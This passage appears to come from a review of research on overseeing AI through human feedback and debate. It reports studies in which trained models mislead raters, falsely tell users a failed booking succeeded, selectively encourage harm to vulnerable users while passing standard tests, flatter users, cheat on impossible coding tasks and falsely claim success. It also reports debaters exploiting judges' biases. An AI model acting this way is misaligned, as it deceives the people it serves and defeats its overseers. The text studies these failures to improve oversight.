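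Replacing the human rater with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. The Meta researchers picked values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy. They then trained a small Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed those values. Emphasising them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. That effect is small given that the researchers picked the values for this tendency, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

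### A disputed experiment

These studies show what raters like, but not whether training a model to win their approval makes them worse at judging its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, while the model argued for one. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

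The researchers tried two reward models for the story questions. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, a program earned reward by passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that students relied on a few simple tests.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
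|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' accuracy. Students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazy. But the wrong programs often passed every test a student wrote, and they were harder to read, so students had to rely on those tests. On the stories, the untrained model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence.

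This looks very much like the worked example, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious problems in the study's code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the story at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance of finding the right answer and no reliable reward for giving it, so its main way to earn a higher score was to sound plausible.

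Chandna and colleagues repaired the version with the general reward model, partly by switching to a newer Llama model that could read a whole story. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as reward rose. They didn't repair the other two versions or repeat the tests with human evaluators. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, where about a third of the problems were too long for the space allowed. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information, but their paper hadn't mentioned the cuts.

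The evaluators' results still count, because the trained models did mislead them more often. But we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training has this effect, and its numbers are probably too high. Together, the study and the critique suggest that approval training favours persuasion when a model can't win more approval by being right. A developer can fix this for story questions by supplying the whole story. There may be no such fix when no rater can recognise the right answer, as with a new result about black holes.

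### Pleasing users

Developers also collect feedback from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama and Gemma models on such feedback, with other language models playing the users. In one setting, a chatbot's ticket-booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

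In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if it were a therapist. When only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, encourage them, and behave properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect any difference in this model.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. That often helped, but the filtering model was another overseer that could miss harmful behavior. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning the weather.

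The researchers simulated all the users and designed them to be easy to exploit. Paid raters are also harder to exploit because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer, so it can use only weaknesses that many raters share, such as the historian's belief that paracetamol is the safe choice with warfarin.

A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The new model did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI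 released it because users had responded well, then began withdrawing it within days.

The trial couldn't have caught the problem because it measured much the same thing the training had rewarded. The testers had only a vague impression, but it came from a different source.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested trained chatbots on 200 people in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see each product's features, which were hidden from the customer. One version had learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and another from ratings given after the customer found out whether the product met their needs. A language model supplied these training ratings.

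| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Customers who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the two chatbots apart until they saw what they had bought. The first chatbot made false claims, such as that a television had 8K resolution. Buying nothing scored zero, and that chatbot's customers scored below zero on average. Their immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

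*RLHS* is more encouraging than the other studies because a fairly simple change to the ratings removed most of the harm. Simulated outcomes were enough for the training, provided the chatbot's sales talk couldn't influence them. But someone has to be able to predict the outcomes reasonably well. That is easy when the question is whether a television has a certain feature. The warfarin question would require good medical knowledge, and a simulation based on the historian's beliefs would show the patient doing fine.

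Other recent studies have found similar side effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% after RLHF, to more than 80%. In the same tests, paltering (misleading people with true statements) rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, though other tests in the study showed increases of only about 4% to 10%. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Its best remedy combined guidance on acceptable strategies, a stronger starting model and a reward that depended partly on how the model persuaded people. This made the model both better behaved and more persuasive, so developers don't always have to give up persuasiveness to get honesty.

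### Where the remaining errors will be

Bowkis and colleagues consider how optimisation pressure would affect a harder task, in which AI agents research whether the next generation of AI is safe to release. Much of that research would be hard to supervise because it has no clear evaluation criteria and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone would make errors that are unusually hard to find.

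Their main reason is that human feedback trains the agents to produce research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch (see the table of obvious and subtle errors).

The agents' mistakes may also be unlike human ones. An agent might save a test of whether a model is scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which the model could read. Few human researchers would do this, so few reviewers would think to check for it. Reviewers would surely notice some strange mistakes, but training would then remove those and leave the ones that nobody notices.

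The errors are also likely to be correlated, because the agents share training data, reward models and often the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Suppose ten studies all conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If half of each study's risk came from one assumption they all shared, the chance would be at least 10%. Reviewers tend to share blind spots too, so adding more reviewers helps less than it seems to.

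Human scientists also write to persuade reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research contains the same sort of errors. They think AI research will be worse because training optimises it more strongly for approval. They also point out that science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it, whereas a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

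There is still little direct evidence that errors gather where reviewers don't look. Bowkis's team cites company reports in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Those figures show that models will pretend to succeed, but the testers could easily spot the pretence because they knew the tasks were impossible. The claim about where errors gather rests mainly on reasoning about what training selects for, with some support from the shop experiment and Wen's disputed experiment.

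Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer may change too. A tired person approves an agent's plan if the summary reads well. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of success, training rewards confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer less likely to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues have no experiment that shows this loop, but people already approve nearly all of a coding agent's requests, so a developer who trained on those approvals would be using decisions made with very little scrutiny.

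### Track records

People can learn over time how far to trust a machine, as long as they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot. For some participants the chatbot always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. Among those who learned the correct answer after each conversation, participants with the helpful chatbot came to trust it more, following it 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those with the unhelpful one. Without that feedback, the unhelpful chatbot still persuaded people 48% of the time, and the helpful one did no better, at 38%.

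These chatbots were instructed to argue for a position, and the researchers had picked questions that people often get wrong. Even so, people learned nothing from five conversations with a chatbot that was wrong every time unless someone else gave them the answers. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

An overseer without an answer key might keep a record of how often she approves the model's answers. If the model was trained on her approvals, this record is circular, because it measures the model by the same approval it was trained to win. In the example of the 100 answers, the model would appear to have improved from 50% to 90%.

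Even a record based on known answers can miss rare failures. The therapy chatbot behaved well with 98% of its users. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six with the vulnerable 2%, and a reviewer would have to recognise what was wrong in those conversations.

### Confidence and explanations

How confident a model sounds is a less useful guide to whether it is right if raters reward confidence. Hosking's crowd workers missed more errors in answers that sounded confident, so training on such ratings could make a model sound confident whether or not it is right. In the story task, Wen's evaluators approved more wrong answers with complete confidence in their judgment after the model was trained.

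Training a model to win approval less directly affects a measure such as Jain's, which counts how often repeated runs of the AI rater agree. But that measure would still fail if the model had learned one convincing wrong answer and gave it every time.

Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't help much either. When Sharma and colleagues challenged Claude 1.3 on questions it had answered correctly, it wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. Claude 1.3 is an old model, but a model that has learned to agree with people will also agree with their doubts, so users can't tell from its apology whether it was wrong.

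In earlier experiments, several of the people who caught wrong explanations had noticed a contradiction. Training a model to win approval can remove such contradictions without correcting the answer, and this seems to have happened in Wen's experiment.

Explanations that people can check should hold up better, because people can see a line that goes through a wall, however pleasant the accompanying text. Quotations are in between, because they can be real without being representative. Suppose seven of ten relevant web pages about warfarin say only that paracetamol is a good choice, and the other three warn about daily use. An assistant that picked three pages at random would have a 29% chance of showing no warning. If daily use were safe and no page warned against it, the chance would be 100%. Three reassuring pages picked at random should therefore raise the historian's confidence that daily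 use is safe from, say, 50% to about 77%.

But if the assistant has learned that raters approve of reassuring pages, it will find three of them in either case. The historian should then stay at 50%, though the screen looks exactly the same. So an overseer needs to know how the model chose the evidence as well as whether the evidence is real. In the story task, Wen's trained model picked out genuine passages that supported wrong answers, and this caused trouble even for evaluators who went back to the text to check. It would help to have the quotations selected by a system that earns nothing from the rater's approval. (Debate sets a second AI system to look for what the first left out, but debaters can also learn to exploit their judge, which a later section discusses.)

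### Phishing, baggage screening and lie detection

Psychologists and security researchers have long studied the errors people make when someone is trying to fool them. Smugglers, for example, hide weapons where screeners are unlikely to see them. People who send phishing emails, which imitate a bank or an employer to steal passwords, can try many versions and reuse the ones that work. This selects for whatever recipients fail to notice, and it is probably the closest older parallel to training a model on approval.

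This research doesn't suggest that people cope well with such opponents. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 review of lie-detection experiments found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Many experiments also leave out the opponent's ability to learn. In the baggage studies described earlier, experimenters placed the targets and didn't adjust them according to what screeners had missed, so real smugglers may do better than those studies suggest.

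The more useful lesson is that some defences work even if the opponent has made a good impression. A security key, a small device for logging in, checks a website's address itself, so a person who has fallen for a fake site can't use the key to log in there. An explosives swab works however innocent the bag looks. Interviewers can hold back a piece of evidence and see whether a suspect's story conflicts with it. The Lean proof checker is a defence of this kind for mathematics, and hidden tests can be one for code as long as the model never trains on them.

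The analogy has limits, though. Someone who sends phishing emails learns only who responded. A model in training learns from thousands of human comparisons, and from a reward model that imitates the raters and can score as many attempts as the developer can pay for. A smuggler would need a working copy of the screener's judgement to have the same advantage. Airports can also open a suspicious bag, and companies can block a suspicious sender, but an AI developer wants the model's work and may have no way to inspect a result that its raters can't follow.

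A liar knows the truth, which gives an interrogator something to look for, but a model trained to win approval may be convincingly wrong without knowing it. Wen and colleagues tried a kind of lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. The method had separated good behaviour from bad almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the model Wen and colleagues had trained for approval, it did little better than chance. If that model had no better program to offer, there may have been no hidden knowledge for the detector to find.

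## Does debate help human judges find the truth?

Debate adds an opponent to counter a model that has learned to win approval. If one AI system shows the historian three reassuring pages about paracetamol, a second system that is rewarded only when the first loses should learn to bring up the page about daily use. In the first experiments with people, debates made judges no more accurate. Some later experiments found a clear benefit, though it depends a lot on what the judge can see and what the debaters know.

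### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe a debate that goes like this:

1. Two AI systems see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes each better at winning.

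The debates are needed only for training. Afterwards, the developer can ask for an answer without a debate, because a system trained against a good opponent should give answers that would hold up in one.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about both places, because each debater picks the objection most likely to win. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because switching concedes that Bali is better than Alaska.

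If lying is harder than refuting a lie, honesty is the best way to win a debate, because a good opponent will expose any dishonesty. Otherwise, training models to win debates could make them very good at lying.

### What the theory assumes about the judge

Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Bob can make Alice say how many there are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one for her to split again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

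Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such an algorithm can solve the problems in a class called P. If one AI system gives it evidence to check, such as the route through a maze, it can handle the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly and enough rounds, it can handle PSPACE, which covers every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, given unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

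The proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) introduces debates in which the honest side can still win with a limited amount.

We can't infer much about human judges from either result. The algorithm applies the same rule every time. It doesn't get tired, prefer the more confident debater or start with an opinion, and it only gets questions that break down into steps with definite answers. The warfarin debate might depend on whether one sentence in a guideline covers daily use, which the historian could check. But if Alice opens with something the historian already believes, such as that paracetamol is the safe choice, Bob's reply may depend on a medical fact that both AI systems accept and the historian doesn't. Irving and colleagues thought debate should work if judges were good enough, but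 they didn't know whether people were, and they described the complexity results as analogies.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment in which the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. The classifier identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

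### Short debates about stories

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took questions from QuALITY, the short-story collection that Bowman's team used, and paid freelance writers to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were crowd workers who had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw quotations the writers had picked, and some saw the arguments as well. Judges did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments. Jain and colleagues later found much the same in fact-checking, where selected quotations helped but a one-turn debate didn't.

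The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The 16 judges had done well in a pilot. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, but these differences could be due to chance.

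Judges in both experiments could look at the story themselves, even if they didn't have time to read all of it. The quotations showed them where to look, so the arguments may have added little.

### When the judge can't see the evidence

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team, could read it and reveal short quotations, which were marked on screen as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies in which the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

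When GPT-4 replaced people as debater and consultant, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers less convincingly than people did. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a person did. Newer models are presumably closer to the debating team in this skill.

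The researchers also examined the judges' mistakes, about 25 in each format. In 13 of the consultancy mistakes, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest debater can supply that evidence, but in 11 of the debate mistakes they left out something important from the story. In eight of the debate mistakes, the judge stopped after one round or right after a change of mind, before anyone could respond. A rule requiring one more round would address those.

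Judges were also overconfident. The researchers scored them on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. A judge who answered "50%" at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultancies, so they did slightly better than that baseline with debates and worse with consultancies.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from debate with AI debaters. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges, who again couldn't see the story, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. Model judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time.

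Picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments made model judges less accurate in consultancy, because consultants improved most at defending wrong answers, but more accurate in debate, because the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew. This is what you would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, picking from 16 arguments is a mild form of optimisation pressure, and training a model to win would put much more pressure on the judge.

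Both experiments set a low bar for debate to beat, since a real model may be right far more than half the time. In Michael's experiment, judges were right 60% of the time when a human consultant was lying, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. If the consultant had been honest nine times out of ten and judges had reacted in the same way, their accuracy would have been

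0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85%

which is about what they achieved with debate. Debate has an advantage when the model is wrong. With a lone consultant defending it, judges rejected the wrong answer 60% of the time, and with an opponent present they rejected it 84% of the time. An overseer is mainly there for those cases.

The other limitation is that the story was hidden from the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested model judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe the benefits of debate on those tasks as weak or absent. They suspect that some of the gain in the story experiments came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than from the judge getting better at checking an answer.

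### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael's judges hadn't read the science fiction stories they were asked about, so they had no strong views and nearly always started close to 50%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested judges who already had views, using claims about COVID-19, such as whether home-made cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim with references to sources, and the judge could question them.

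Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant who was wrong half the time. Accuracy fell most with consultancy among judges with mainstream views, by more than seven points. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge switched about half the time. Sceptics' accuracy rose by seven points with debate and five with consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

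*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), accepted this year at the AI conference NeurIPS, reports a larger study with 507 people. The researchers chose scientific subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and the 3D printing of human organs. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half of the participants started with the wrong belief.

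Participants then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it paid for some research into them and lost interest. Someone who thinks supersonic passenger planes never existed will tend to pick the second, which is false. Participants next either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and chose again. There was no hidden text this time, and the researchers had told participants not to look anything up.

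| Share of correct answers | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a different question on the same subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three people | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
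| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The main result, the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, comes from 92 people. Nineteen of them switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. That is 35% of those who started out wrong and 11% of those who started out right, so the debates tended to move people toward the right answer. With consultancy, about four in ten people switched, whether they had started out right or wrong. Consultancy participants' average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

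These results call for some caution. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. Its final score has a margin of error of about ten points, so that score by itself doesn't rule out that people were still doing no better than guessing. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance. When the people who read a debate before discussing it are added, the published percentages imply that the three groups together, more than 300 people, went from about 48% to 59%. That gain is smaller but based on a better sample.

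Accuracy rose most among people who began with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but more than half of them still answered incorrectly. It is also unclear how much people learned about the subject. When the final question was about a different aspect of it, they scored 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

Of the people who rated their confidence at 75 or more after the debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in that analysis. A developer could therefore accept the confident verdicts and get a second opinion on the others.

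### Voting and discussion

In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that several judges might vote and that better judges could have more weight. Carro and colleagues tested both ideas by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy in the study, 65.3%, but it got only two more groups right than a simple majority did. The researchers also formed the groups afterwards from answers they already had, so it would be worth repeating the test with real panels.

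If three judges are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If each judge is right 57.6% of the time, the accuracy people reached after the debate, a majority vote of three is right 61% of the time. At 41.3%, their accuracy before the debate, the vote is right only 37% of the time. Voting amplifies the judges' existing tendency, so it helps only if the debate has first persuaded most of them of the right answer. If 70% of raters still preferred the wrong answer about warfarin after a debate, a majority vote of three would choose it 78% of the time.

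Human judges were no more accurate after discussing the debate in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes (62.2%, compared with 63.0% before). The small improvement after discussions with two AI models could be due to chance. Developers who can afford three judges should probably have them vote separately, which is also easier to organise.

Debate had much less predictable effects on model judges. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which may be due to chance), and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so they had less room to improve than people did. Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give some models false beliefs, which debate corrected in some models but not in others.

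Discussion among copies of one model tended to favour the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a model that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a model that alone held the wrong answer. Panels of seven that mixed different models did better, improving from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. Those panels also had varied personas, so the mixture of models may not fully explain the better result.

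### Showing the opposing case

The main feature of debate as an interface is that it always shows the judge the case against an answer. Psychologists have long recommended considering the opposite to counter confirmation bias, but people then have to come up with the opposing case themselves, which is hard in an unfamiliar subject. Recchia's participants often failed to find objections to a model's wrong answers, and those who had read arguments for both sides were less likely to accept such answers.

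Whether the two sides respond to each other may not matter much. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with "double consultancy", in which a model judge reads two separate cases for opposing answers. On easier questions about stories, the judge was right 73.5% of the time after reading one case, 82.2% after two and 82.5% after a debate. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%. The second case therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the harder ones. Elasky and colleagues similarly found that a critic's opening statement gave model judges the full benefit of debate, and that further rounds hardly changed their verdicts.

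Showing both sides can also make people doubt a right answer, as it did in Si's experiment. Nor is it always better than giving people good sources. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Li Shi and others in which debates between several AI personas changed people's beliefs no more than ordinary search results did. The debates did offer some protection to people especially prone to bias.

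### What the debaters need to know

An opposing case helps a judge only if the debater making it has information the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues tested this with programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancies, the proposer defended its own answer without a critic, so it never had to argue for an answer it had judged false.

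Debate raised the judge's score in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones only in the three pairings where debate helped. The judges in those pairings ended up within three points of their critic's own score, so they had more or less acquired the critic's ability.

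The two groups of judges also behaved differently. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem for themselves. Among the correct verdicts the researchers examined in one unsuccessful pairing, the judge did so in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. It summarised what the critic had said instead of checking it, like a pilot who trusts the alert display and doesn't look at the other instruments. There were only five pairings, and because a weak critic and a careless judge always occurred together, the experiment can't show which matters more.

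If neither debater knows that regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect, the historian won't learn it from their debate, even if both are honest. But as models improve, they will more often know things that a human judge doesn't. The condition about checking will be harder to meet, because a judge who can't follow a result about black holes may not be able to check an objection to it either.

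Researchers in most of these experiments instructed models to argue rather than training them to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did train them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems and a weaker model as the judge. When they trained a single model on the judge's approval, the judge got steadily worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, and eventually the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. When they trained the model against a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded by an automatic answer checker, and it stayed high as training continued. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

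The critic also had a word limit, because without one it soon learned to win nearly every debate by writing at length. The judge was always a model, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would judge debaters trained on human verdicts.

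## Can debaters exploit a judge's biases, and what might prevent it?

Debaters earn their reward by winning, so training teaches them whatever wins debates. If judges prefer longer speeches or more technical language, a debater can improve its chances of winning with those as well as with good evidence.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University published in October 2026, tests how much such tricks sway human judges. The researchers based the debates on four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original mystery had often suspected them. The researchers gave both systems the whole story and told them not to make up facts, while the judges knew only what the debaters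 told them. Each side introduced the case, made its accusation and rebutted the other side's.

For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a rhetorical trick in its accusation and rebuttal. In half of these 16, the side accusing the culprit used the trick, and in the other half, the side accusing the innocent suspect used it. This made 68 debates. Each of 369 people judged one debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they picked the right side.

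| Trick | What the researchers changed | Shift towards the side using it (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Added another supporting reason and more words | 11.1 |
| Anchoring | Changed where earlier information came up again in the argument | 9.2 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language that added no substance | 7.2 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as pretending there were only two options | 7.1 |
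| All four together | | 8.6 |

A typical trick would therefore raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to about 59%, or lower it to about 41% if the opponent used the trick. The combined result for the four tricks is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single trick had a statistically significant effect, because too few people saw each one. The differences between tricks are well within the margin of error, so the study provides no evidence that length is worse than jargon.

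Only 30% of the people who saw a trick could say afterwards which side had used it. Those 88 people chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the trick may have protected them, but the researchers asked the question after the verdict, and people who had decided against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap looks like a bigger problem than any of the tricks. However, the speaking order never changed within a story, so the figures compare two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Even if judges do favor the first speaker, a developer can deal with this fairly easily by running each debate in both orders with different judges.

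### An opponent who didn't reply

Debate is supposed to work because an opponent can point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The opponent could not do so in this experiment, because the researchers added a trick to one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged from the plain debate. A judge who read a false dilemma, for example, saw a rebuttal written for the version without it. The result shows that judges are open to unanswered tricks, but a trained opponent might have reduced the effect considerably.

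The researchers also selected the debates for persuasiveness. Six AI models judged each candidate debate, and it went into the study only if at least one model switched to the side using the trick and none switched away. Otherwise, the researchers regenerated it. This process imitates an attacker reasonably well, since training also keeps what works on a judge. But it means 8.6 points isn't an estimate of how much ordinary jargon or padding sways people.

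Judges also had little else to base their decisions on. Each story had about the same number of judges, so the figures of 63% and 41% imply that they were right only about 52% of the time overall. Style probably has more influence when a judge can hardly tell which side is right. Because nobody judged the same cases under consultancy, where a single AI advises the judge, we can't tell from the study whether debate is more or less open to these tricks.

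In real training, both debaters would learn the same tricks. Suppose judges pick the right side 70% of the time after plain speeches. Under the study's statistical model, a typical trick would lower that to 62% if only the wrong side used it, and raise it to 77% if only the right side did. If both sides used it, the effects would cancel and accuracy would stay at 70%.

The most dangerous tricks are those that help wrong answers more than right ones. Fallacies may be among them, because a debater with a sound argument needs them less. The study's main result doesn't settle whether they are, because it combines tricks used by both sides. The researchers also told the debaters what to do, so the debaters didn't discover the tricks themselves.

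### Critics trained to win

Two experiments in 2026 trained debaters against a judge and reached rather different conclusions. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a single Gemini model played both Alice, who solved a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. As the previous section described, training with a critic in this way kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer than training without one.

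According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) also made the model's answers more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploited the judge more as training went on. The key difference, in their view, is that Wells's problems were easier, and the model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly. They suggest this is why Wells's team handicapped the model by limiting how long it could think. Kenton's team used harder problems, which left the model more to learn in both roles.

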